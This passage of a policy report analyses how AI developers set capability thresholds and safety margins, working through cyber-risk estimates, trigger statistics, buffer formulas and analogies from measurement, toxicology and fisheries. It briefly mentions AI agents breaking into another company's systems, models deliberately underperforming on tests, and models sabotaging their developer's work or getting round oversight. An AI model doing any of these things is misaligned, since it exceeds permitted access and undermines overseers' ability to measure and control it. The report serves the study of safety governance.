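The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, and they acknowledge that a total above $1 billion does not mean any one incident would reach that amount.

In the researchers' table, only disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise of a whole country's systems cost more than $1 billion per attack on average. Multiplying the extra attempts at these attacks by their chance of success gives 0.0026 additional incidents a year, or about one every 380 years. This estimate is probably too low, since other kinds of attack would occasionally cost far more than their average, and the researchers deliberately assumed that Mythos Preview gives little help to the most capable attackers. Still, under the same inputs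 that put the yearly total at 68 times the reference, the model would rarely cause a disaster of the size the law describes.

A yearly limit of $1 billion is also very strict for cybercrime, because it is so common. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that an increase of about 0.2 per cent would reach the limit. A question on the forum LessWrong, *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, extends this reasoning to ordinary software. If cybercrime costs over a trillion dollars, making attackers 1 per cent more productive does more than $10 billion of harm, which seems to imply that governments should ban useful software improvements. This calculation leaves out the benefits of those improvements, as does a regulator's limit on gross harm.

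It would also be impossible to confirm afterwards that a model had crossed the limit. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on cybercrime are too incomplete to show gradual increases caused by AI. They suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware.

For large attacks, a narrower estimate that excludes everyday fraud may be more useful. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers only malicious programs that spread by themselves. It concludes that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most powerful kind of exploit, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of additional harm a year. This figure is also uncertain, because the evidence includes historical cases and a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters, but it links a specific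 ability to a specific harm.

### A trigger that depends on one success

Anterola and colleagues propose several triggers for cyber risk. Under the lowest, developers would strengthen their safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step attack on the range. Higher triggers would cover finding new software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets without human help. No model released before 2026 had completed the range. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six, so both had already passed the lowest trigger when the researchers proposed it.

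The rule uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky run. This bound is the lowest true success rate at which a result as good as the observed one would still be plausible. The trigger fires if the bound is above zero.

| Full completions in ten runs | Lower bound on the true rate | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No |
| 1 | 0.3% | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5% | Yes |
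| 3 | 6.7% | Yes |
| 6 | 26% | Yes |

The bound adds no protection against a noisy result. A model with a true success rate of zero could never complete the range, so a single completion always puts the bound above zero, and the rule is equivalent to "at least one run succeeded". A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of setting off the trigger in ten runs and a 99 per cent chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues are therefore right to insist on fixing the number of runs in advance, since a developer could otherwise try to avoid the trigger by running the test only a few times.

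A regulator could make the rule less sensitive to luck by requiring the lower bound to exceed 5 per cent, which would take three completions in ten. But GPT-5.5 would then not have set off the trigger, and a model with a true rate of 20 per cent would be missed about two times in three. For the public, a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm, so it would be safer to use an upper bound and require stronger safeguards unless the developer can show that the true rate is below 5 per cent. As with a clean red-team test, ten failures in a row are too few to show this, and the developer would need 59.

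Anterola and colleagues limited each run to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). In tests on the range, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack within the limit may therefore complete it for an attacker who uses more tokens.

The trigger also has little connection to the estimated harm. With no completions, the calculation still gives $49.9 billion a year under public access, because the assumed increases in phishing, fraud and simpler ransomware do not depend on the range score. Expected harm is therefore already about 50 times the $1 billion reference before the trigger fires, and no score on this test would bring it below the reference. To derive a threshold from expected harm, the researchers would need a test that predicts how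 much a model helps with the common crimes that make up most of their total.

Anterola and colleagues accept that the trigger does not rest on the dollar figures. They justify it by the change from no completions to some, which they regard as a real change in capability that outsiders can verify. This seems reasonable for a warning sign. A shared trigger would also have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike in April 2026. GPT-5.5 crossed a threshold in OpenAI's policy, so OpenAI had to apply safeguards, while Anthropic's formal policy had no cyber threshold.

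### Why there is no figure for biological risk

Anterola and colleagues apply the same equation to biological weapons but do not derive a number, because there is too little evidence. Cybercrime happens constantly, so analysts can use surveys and incident reports to correct poor estimates. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so estimates of the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm they would do are expert judgements that nobody can check against outcomes.

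Biology also has no equivalent of the cyber range that covers the whole task, has been independently validated and is still difficult for the best models. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people come closest. Anthropic measured a 1.82-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.97-fold improvement with Opus 4.5, but judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials. A future trigger might be a simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success above a preset level, such as a doubling, but the expert estimates those simulations need do not yet exist.

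## Triggering safeguards before the threshold is reached

A developer with a capability threshold still has to decide how far below it to place the trigger for safeguards. Tern's developer left ten points, which was little more than a guess. To choose a better margin, it would have to estimate how much more capable a model could be when someone misuses it than its last test showed. The developer may improve the model before the next test, users may add tools or train it further, and the test may have missed some of what the model could already do.

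### The buffer as a product

Suppose the developer measures capability on a scale where one model can be twice as capable as another, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. The gap between trigger and threshold, which companies often call a buffer, is then a product:

B = g × u × m

Here g is the growth in capability between tests, u is the capability that tools and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) add after a test, and m is the factor by which the test understates the model's ability. The trigger should be the threshold divided by B.

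If capability doubles every d months and tests are T months apart, capability grows by a factor of g = 2^(T/d) between tests. With a doubling every four months and a test every six, g is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A model that scores just below the trigger at one test could have a successor about 2.8 times as capable by the next.

For the other two factors, suppose that tools raise ability by half (u = 1.5) and that the test understates ability by a factor of 1.6. The first number is invented, and the second is based on the cyber range, where letting models use ten times as many tokens improved their performance by up to 59 per cent. The buffer is then 2.8 × 1.5 × 1.6, or about 6.8. If the threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, the trigger should be at about six hours. A developer that allowed only for progress would set it at 14 hours.

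This leaves no time to build safeguards. A developer can hold back its new model while it builds them, but to have them ready when the model reaches the threshold, it has to add the building time to T. Adding three months raises g to 4.8 and lowers the trigger to about three and a half hours.

Multiplying g by u can overstate the buffer. Doubling times are usually based on the best results achieved with each model, so part of the trend comes from better tools and prompting. A developer that takes g from such a trend and multiplies it by u counts some of the improvement twice. The product can also understate the buffer, because a doubling time is an average and a single new model can improve by much more.

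For downloadable weights, u keeps growing after release. If tools and fine-tuning multiply u by 1.5 every six months, it will be about five times as large for a model that people still use two years later. Because the developer cannot recall published weights, the first trigger has to allow for growth over the whole time people use the model.

### What testers fail to bring out

Under-elicitation can come from simple omissions. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in the public change log for its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said it had begun to track such gaps.

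Repeated attempts matter a great deal for undetected misuse. If a model solves a problem in 3 per cent of attempts, a tester who allows ten attempts has a 26 per cent chance of seeing a solution. A misuser who makes 100 attempts has a 95 per cent chance, provided they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The tester's result is a fair guide to what a misuser can get if the developer's monitoring would close the account after ten attempts, but it is far too low if the misuser goes unnoticed. A higher evasion rate therefore calls for a larger m as well as better safeguards.

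The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May 2025 required testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible. They had to test models without safety training, because that training could hide dangerous abilities, and consider what abilities a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, expert prompting and software tools. The company also left a safety margin in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing, though it said that estimating these effects was very difficult.

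Google makes a similar allowance. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, so Google's evaluations have to be conservative. The company makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than its own staff. This seems reasonable because its staff do AI research themselves, but few of them have similar experience with fraud or building weapons.

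### How late a set of tests notices a crossing

So far m has been a guess. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a more systematic approach by modelling how late a set of tests detects that an AI system has crossed a threshold. They make three main assumptions:

1. All dangers lie on a single scale, y, from mild to severe.
2. At each level of danger, the tests have a sensitivity, r(y), which is the rate at which they reveal that a system has reached that level.
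3. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed. A test for a danger beyond the system's true ability always comes back negative, so there are no false alarms.

If the system's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

When the sensitivity is a constant r, the probability of a miss is exp(−r(y − y*)). A system that has just crossed the threshold is easy to miss, because few tests apply to the narrow range between the threshold y* and its true level y. As the system improves, more tests apply and a miss becomes less likely.

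In the first example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems advance one step at a time. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. On average, the more sensitive tests detect the crossing half a step late and the weaker tests detect it 1.5 steps late. The weaker tests also have a just under 10 per cent chance of missing it. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results. If a step were one doubling and took four months, the average delays would be two months for the more sensitive tests and six months for the weaker ones.

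Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators have too little money to develop tests for severe dangers, so sensitivity falls to 0.1 beyond level 6. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from almost zero to about 10 per cent with the better tests, and from just under 10 per cent to 40 per cent with the weaker ones. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time. Tests therefore have to extend well past the level the developer wants to detect. One advantage of a low trigger is that more tests lie above it.

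All these numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues treat infrequent testing only in words. They warn that a developer who samples only a few jumps in capability may suddenly find that it has badly underestimated the danger. Their formula can be extended to cover the spacing of tests. Put the trigger b steps below the capability threshold and test every s steps. In the worst case, the last test before the model reaches the threshold takes place almost s steps too early, which leaves only b − s steps in which the tests can reveal that it has passed the trigger. To keep the chance of a miss at or below δ, the developer needs

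b = s + ln(1/δ)/r

The next table gives the resulting buffers for a 10 per cent chance of a miss, again assuming that a step is one doubling and takes four months. These buffers replace g × m and exclude anything users add later.

| Time between tests | Buffer with sensitive tests (r = 2) | Buffer with weak tests (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6.3 | 69 |
| Three months | 3.7 | 41 |

Testing twice as often cuts the buffer by about 40 per cent, while making the tests four times as sensitive cuts it by about 90 per cent. In the model, repeating a test on the same system gives no new information, so testing more often does not reveal what the tests miss. A developer with weak tests should spend money on improving them before it spends money on testing more often.

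The formula also implies that developers should space tests by progress rather than by the calendar. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, six months would cover three doublings instead of 1.5, and the buffer with sensitive tests would rise from 6.3 to 18.

Nobody can yet put real numbers into this model. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer test sensitivity from published evaluations, and they say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. A single scale cannot describe an AI system that is dangerous in biology and harmless elsewhere. If more capable systems deliberately do badly on tests, sensitivity will fall when the developer most needs it. The comparison between the frequency and quality of testing is probably more reliable than any of the figures, since it depends mainly on the idea that a test can miss the same thing twice.

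### Buffers in company frameworks

Anthropic came closest of any company to publishing a numerical buffer. Its first policy, in force from September 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that expresses a model's improvement as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. A year later, the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

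In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to a full round of tests when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The factor of four was the spacing between tests, while the earlier factor of six was the distance from the threshold. A developer that combined the two would have a factor of 1.5 left to cover any capability that users add or testers miss.

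The pace of progress determines which of the two conditions comes first. For illustration, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a ninefold rise in effective compute from one year's progress. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes seven to eight months, so the six-month limit would apply first. If a model scored just below the threshold, the 2025 policy let the company's Responsible Scaling Officer restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

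Anthropic originally tested every three months. In October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, it moved to every six months to avoid rushed elicitation. If capability doubles every four months, the change raises g from 1.7 to 2.8. The longer interval is worthwhile only if the extra time improves the tests enough to reduce m by about 40 per cent.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up its unconditional promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards. The April version has no compute multiple and no preset test score. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months arguing for its view of the risk, and adds a discussion whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. The company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also concedes that developers may differ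 greatly on what good risk assessment is. This approach is probably more honest than a sixfold buffer that nobody could measure, but it gives outsiders less to check.

Google has kept a buffer but doesn't publish its size. It calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier". An alert means a model may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment, so the alert threshold mainly covers g. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold. It also runs lighter checks on new versions of a model between full assessments, which shortens the effective interval.

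After an alert, Google's experts assess how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response, which usually means applying safeguards. If they decide that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may reset the alert threshold. Resetting it makes sense if the first alert came too early, but Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning, in which people under a deadline dismiss the first warning as a false alarm, among the barriers to effective testing. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a reset was justified, because Google publishes neither the old threshold nor the new one.

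In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels, which mark the point where a model could do significant but not severe harm. An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the new levels will help Google spot less extreme risks sooner. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another a model's ability to understand its situation and get round oversight. There is none for cyberattacks. Google requires an assessment of the remaining risk when a model reaches a tracked level, but requires a safety case only at the critical level.

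OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI describes High as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. Neither definition includes a numerical buffer. The April 2025 version was still in use in October 2026, pending a planned rewrite, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

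### Acting as though a model has crossed

Developers can also allow for uncertainty by treating a threshold as crossed when they cannot show otherwise. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards although it had not concluded that the model had reached its threshold for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI did the same for biological and chemical risk with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and for cyber risk with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

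This kind of precaution is a margin with no stated size. Its size depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose the threshold is again the ability to complete 40-hour tasks, and a test could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Once the measured value is above 13 hours, the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so it has to add safeguards. With a test that is wrong by at most a factor of 1.5, it could wait until 27 hours to add them, which gives developers a good reason to improve their tests.

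OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after several days of internal evaluations, the company "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, began monitoring its use in all applications where it could act on its own, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements.

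These measures slowed OpenAI's model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of a separate incident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

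OpenAI attributes the change to more evidence and further evaluations. If so, Astra may already have been at the Critical level on 7 August, and the precaution protected against an inconclusive test rather than future progress. Precautionary classification has this limitation in general, because "cannot rule out" describes a model that already exists, whereas Google's alert thresholds are meant to give warning of the next one. A developer that relied on precautionary classification alone would have m in its buffer but not g.

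Cheaper models can also gain dangerous abilities as AI progresses. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, within two months of designating Astra, and said that it too met the Critical cyber threshold. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra costs half as much to use as the earlier GPT-5.6 Terra. A developer that tested only its most powerful model would miss a cheaper model crossing the threshold.

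### Rule or judgement

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 followed from its 2025 policy, which required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic anticipated in the policy that, for a substantial period, testers might be unable to show either that a model was close to a threshold or that it was sufficiently far below it.

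The rule still left a great deal to judgement, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. A stricter reader of the rule with similar doubts might have treated the threshold as crossed.

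For Astra, judgement seems to have played a larger part. OpenAI cited its evaluations "in addition to expert assessments" and gave no score that would have made the finding automatic. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, oversees OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticises the framework because its sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work. The post concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

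Judgement lets experts deal with surprising results that no rule covers, and they can act quickly. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it. But a company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that the evidence is good enough, and outsiders cannot point to a number that it ignored. A rule based on an upper bound, like the one suggested above for the cyber range, would narrow this discretion. Engineers use a formal version of such a rule, called a guard band, when they check parts against a tolerance. Experts would still have to choose the test and estimate its error, but they would have to do so before seeing the result.

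### The case for intermediate levels

OpenAI's framework had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) until the company dropped the lower two in April 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that those two levels didn't change what the company did, because every model was at least Low and everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium ones. But it argues that they were still useful because they gave people a scale on which to place a model and discuss how fast the danger was growing.

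The detection-lag model supports this argument. Bova and colleagues find that evaluators who concentrate on a single distant threshold miss the trend leading up to it. Because they see no sign of danger, these evaluators may invest too little in tests or even encourage faster progress. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests for severe dangers and tests close to the current level of AI.

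An intermediate level also allows a smaller response to weaker evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one for AI research, which a model reached if it could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model below this level was clearly below the full thresholds. When a model reached it, the company would begin testing for the full thresholds, and it aimed to have its stronger security largely in place by then. In the 2026 policy, the company says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

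More levels also mean more decisions to dispute and more alarms to reset, and a level that requires no action has little use. An extra level seems worth adding when it triggers work that takes a long time, such as building classifiers or designing harder tests, and that would do little harm if the alarm were false.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of such levels for the whole industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models that cross each level. The first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations.

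A shared measure such as perplexity, which developers can track during training, would make it easier to space tests by progress. But perplexity covers only part of the buffer. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore need very different triggers if misusers can improve one more than the other after release.

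## Choosing the size of the margin

Experts broadly agree that AI thresholds should allow for uncertainty, but they don't agree on how large the allowance should be. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. They generally thought that thresholds should account for uncertainties and that whoever sets them should justify them, but they reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold. Tern's developer had the same difficulty when it doubled its measured evasion rate, because it had no particular reason to multiply by two rather than three or ten.

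A more systematic approach is to write down how uncertain the estimate is and then choose a rule that sets the margin based on that uncertainty.

### One estimate, four limits

Suppose a developer's best guess is that 1 per cent of misuse attempts get past its safeguards, but it thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 1 per cent as below, and as likely to be five times higher as five times lower. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, describes this kind of uncertainty. If the natural logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 1.5, one standard deviation is a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true rate lies between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent.

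As before, residual risk is proportional to the evasion rate and harm rises tenfold with each step of capability. An evasion rate of 1 per cent therefore puts the limit two steps above c₀, the limit for an unprotected model. The developer could instead use one of three higher rates:

- The mean, if it judges releases by their expected harm. The mean is exp(1.5²/2), or 3.1, times the median, because a rate ten times too high adds far more harm than a rate ten times too low removes.
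- The 95th percentile, if it wants 95 per cent assurance that harm stays within T. This is exp(1.645 × 1.5), or 11.8, times the median.
- The worst case, in which every attempt gets through.

| Rule | Evasion rate used | Margin below the median-based limit | Chance that harm exceeds T | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | None | 50% | 3.1 × T |
| Mean | 3.1% | 0.5 of a step | 23% | T |
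| 95 per cent assurance | 11.8% | 1.1 steps | 5% | 0.26 × T |
| Worst case | 100% | 2 steps | 0% | 0.03 × T |

(The distribution allows about a one-in-1,000 chance of a rate above 100 per cent, which is impossible. Counting those cases as 100 per cent lowers the mean only to 3.0 per cent.)

T is an amount of expected harm, so its definition requires at least the mean rule. A developer that puts its best guess into the formula is using the median, and in this example it accepts expected harm of three times T, the level it has declared intolerable.

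### Matching the rule to the harm

Setting the margin at the mean estimate suits harms that are frequent, moderate and repairable, such as most fraud. Some models will turn out worse than expected and others better. The developer soon learns from complaints that its estimate was wrong, and if it fixes the problem within a month, the excess harm lasts only a month.

One can argue for using the mean for catastrophes too, because the yearly chance of an attack is proportional to the evasion rate. A rate known to be exactly 3.1 per cent therefore implies the same chance of an attack as the uncertain rate in the example, which has a mean of 3.1 per cent. Someone who accepts the risk at the known rate has no obvious reason to reject it at the uncertain one.

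But this assumes that the developer has estimated the spread correctly, and nobody has measured it. If the standard deviation is actually 2, the mean evasion rate is about 5.6 per cent, again counting impossible values as 100. Expected harm would be 1.8 × T under the mean rule, but about half of T under the 95 per cent rule. The stricter rule therefore allows for error in the spread as well as in the rate.

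Mistakes about catastrophic harm are also harder to correct. Developers can learn little about the risk from years without an attack, so a limit that is too lenient may stay in force for as long as people use the model. If that limit allows an epidemic, nobody can undo the harm, whereas a developer can later relax a limit that is too strict.

Choosing a percentile implies a judgement about how bad it is to be too lenient compared with too strict. If the loss from a mistake is proportional to its size in steps, the 95 per cent rule minimises expected loss when a step too lenient is 19 times as bad as a step too strict (0.95/0.05). If both are equally bad, the median is best. A ratio of 19 looks high for petty fraud and low for an engineered epidemic, for which a regulator might prefer 99 per cent assurance or more. A high percentile limits how often harm exceeds T, but not by how much. In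 the 5 per cent of cases where harm exceeds T under the 95 per cent rule, it averages more than twice T.

The worst-case rule is easy to defend for downloadable weights, because the developer should expect an evasion rate close to 100 per cent anyway. It also makes sense for a severe harm when the developer has no usable estimate of that rate. The rule has a serious drawback for a hosted model with well-tested safeguards. It sets the same limit whether the safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts or none, so it gives the developer no reason to improve them.

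The choice of rule can decide whether a model is released, as Tern's case shows. Tern's red team measured an evasion rate of 2 per cent, and its risk would reach the harm level at 10 per cent, so the total margin was fivefold. If 2 per cent is the median and the spread is as above, expected harm is about 0.6 × T, but harm has a 14 per cent chance of exceeding T. Tern therefore passes under the mean rule and fails under the 95 per cent rule. The stricter rule seems right because Tern's harm level concerned attacks that kill more than fifty people, so the developer should have tested more or released Tern only to vetted users.

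### Guard bands in measurement

Guard bands allow for the error of the instrument that engineers use to check a part. A standard guide is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces JCGM 106, a document by an international committee on measurement. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, the highest permissible true value, from the acceptance limit, the highest permissible reading. The gap between them is the guard band, with a width of

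w = r × U, where U = 2u

Here u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement, treated as a standard deviation, and r is a multiplier, commonly 1. With r = 1 and normally distributed errors, a part that passes has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of being outside the tolerance, which occurs when the reading is exactly on the acceptance limit.

Without a guard band, a part whose reading is right at the limit has a 50 per cent chance of being outside the tolerance, as under the median rule. OIML calls accepting parts without a guard band "simple acceptance", or "shared risk" because the producer and the user share the consequences of mistakes. They usually agree beforehand that the measurement is accurate enough. In one example from the inspection of measuring instruments, U can be at most a third of the largest permitted error.

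In the evasion example, the usual guard band is two standard deviations on the log scale, a factor of exp(3), or about 20. The developer would have to assume an evasion rate of 20 per cent, which gives a margin of 1.3 steps, slightly more than under the 95 per cent rule. If better testing halved the standard deviation, the margin would also halve, to about 0.65 of a step, which gives the developer a reason to improve its tests that a fixed margin would not.

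Engineers sometimes put the guard band on the other side of the limit, so that they reject an item only on clear evidence. OIML gives the example of police who use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above. An AI rule that requires safeguards only once tests prove that a model has crossed a threshold gives developers the same benefit of the doubt. This is fair to a driver who may have to go to court, but it is hard to justify when the public would suffer from a mistake. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" decision on Astra placed the guard band on the side that protects the public.

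OIML treats choosing both limits as a business or policy decision, which suggests that a regulator, rather than the developer's test engineers, should choose the percentile for an AI threshold. Its method also needs an estimate of the error. In another of its examples, a laboratory that screens livestock for a banned steroid adds a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples and measures how much its readings vary. A developer can similarly test its monitors on imitation misuse.

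The statistics apply less well to misuse. OIML assumes that the quantity has an essentially unique true value and that engineers have corrected for any known significant systematic error, but an evasion rate depends on who is attacking and changes when someone publishes a new bypass. If every tester overlooks the same kind of misuse, their results may agree closely but all be wrong, and a guard band based on the variation between them will be too narrow.

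Wrong decisions are also more common when many items are close to the limit. A factory can avoid this by aiming for the middle of the tolerance range, where measurement error rarely matters, but a developer that releases the most capable model its limit permits will be close to the limit almost every time.

### Tenfold factors in toxicology

Toxicologists often have to set a safe dose for people from experiments on animals, without knowing how differently people and animals respond to the chemical. They divide the experimental dose by an uncertainty factor. The US Environmental Protection Agency wrote in 2002 that the factor for going from animals to humans is typically 10, which assumes that people are ten times as sensitive as the animals. Toxicologists commonly apply another factor of 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, so the permitted dose falls to a hundredth of the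 experimental dose.

In the evasion example, a factor of 10 gives a margin of one step, close to what the 95 per cent rule gives, and a factor of 100 gives two steps, the same as the worst case.

These factors are defaults, and better data can replace them. The US emergency management agency, FEMA, describes factors of 10 or 3 as common when there are no data on the specific compound. The EPA splits the animal-to-human factor into two parts, one for how much of a chemical reaches the affected tissue and one for how strongly the tissue reacts. If scientists can calculate the first part for an inhaled chemical, they drop it from the default and keep a factor of 10^0.5, rounded to 3, for the second.

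An AI regulator could adopt this arrangement almost unchanged. It might require a factor of 3 each for the difference between testers and real misusers, bypasses discovered after release, and misuse that looks like ordinary work. A developer that measured one of these gaps could replace the default with its own figure. Defaults would be especially useful while nobody can estimate the spread. They would also prevent a developer from shrinking its margin just by claiming to be confident.

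However, toxicology's factors aren't necessarily the right size for AI. People look for new ways around a safeguard, whereas a chemical doesn't become more poisonous when a regulator sets a limit. Toxicologists can also compare animals with people for chemicals with data on both. Nobody has a comparable record of red-team results and true evasion rates for the same models, so the factor of 3 suggested here could be much too small or much too large.

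### Catch targets in fisheries

US fishery managers have a problem closer to undetected misuse, because they have to limit a total catch that they only partly observe. NOAA Fisheries (2018), the federal agency responsible for sea fishing, sets out guidelines for the regional councils that draw up the rules. (The guidelines are advisory, as the Federal Register (2016) makes clear.) They provide for several levels of yearly catch:

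1. The overfishing limit is the catch above which overfishing occurs.
2. The acceptable catch allows for scientific uncertainty, such as errors in the estimated size of the stock. It cannot exceed the overfishing limit and is usually lower.
3. The catch limit cannot exceed the acceptable catch. If boats exceed it, the council has to take corrective measures.
4. The catch target allows for management uncertainty, which includes late reports, false reports and catches that nobody reports.

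In an invented example, the overfishing limit is 1,000 tonnes, and the council sets both the acceptable catch and the catch limit at 850 tonnes and the target at 765. If boats take 10 per cent more than they report, a reported catch of 765 tonnes means a real catch of about 842, which is still within the catch limit. Without the target, the council would close the fishery at a reported 850 tonnes, when the real catch was 935.

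The guidelines suggest that councils accept no more than a 50 per cent risk that the acceptable catch will cause overfishing. For some stocks, the Gulf of Mexico council can choose a risk of 50, 40 or 30 per cent, with 30 per cent as the default, according to its *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019). In the evasion example, a 30 per cent risk means assuming a rate of 2.2 per cent, which gives a margin of about a third of a step. That is more lenient than the mean rule, but a council can reduce the next year's catch if it was wrong, and fish stocks can often recover.

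AI developers could separate the two uncertainties in the same way, with one margin for errors in their estimates of how much harm a capability can do and another for misuse that their safeguards and monitors miss. Outsiders could then see which uncertainty each margin covers, and developers could reduce one margin without changing the other.

If a fishery council proposes a catch limit equal to the overfishing limit, with no margin, the government may presume that the proposal won't prevent overfishing unless the council provides enough analysis to justify it. An AI regulator could likewise presume that a threshold without a margin is unsafe. If the catch exceeds its limit more than once in four years, the council should re-examine the whole system. Similarly, an AI regulator could require a developer to revise its margin if evasion exceeded the assumed rate in two of its last four assessments.

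But fishery managers know more about what they are missing than AI developers do. They can estimate the unreported catch from landing reports, observers on boats and surveys of the stock. A developer may be missing most of its misusers, as in the capture–recapture example, and a margin of 10 per cent would then make almost no difference. Where councils cannot calculate an uncertainty, NOAA Fisheries tells them to use a proxy, such as a comparison with other stocks. In AI, such a comparison is a poor substitute because safeguards differ so much between companies.

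### When margins combine

Suppose that the evasion rate, the number of attempts and the chance of success could each be three times as high as the developer thinks. Multiplying the three factors gives 27, a margin of 1.4 steps. If the errors are independent, though, they will seldom all go the wrong way at once. Scientists usually combine independent random errors by adding their squares and taking the square root. For factors, the calculation uses logarithms:

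exp(√(3 × (ln 3)²)) = exp(1.90) = 6.7

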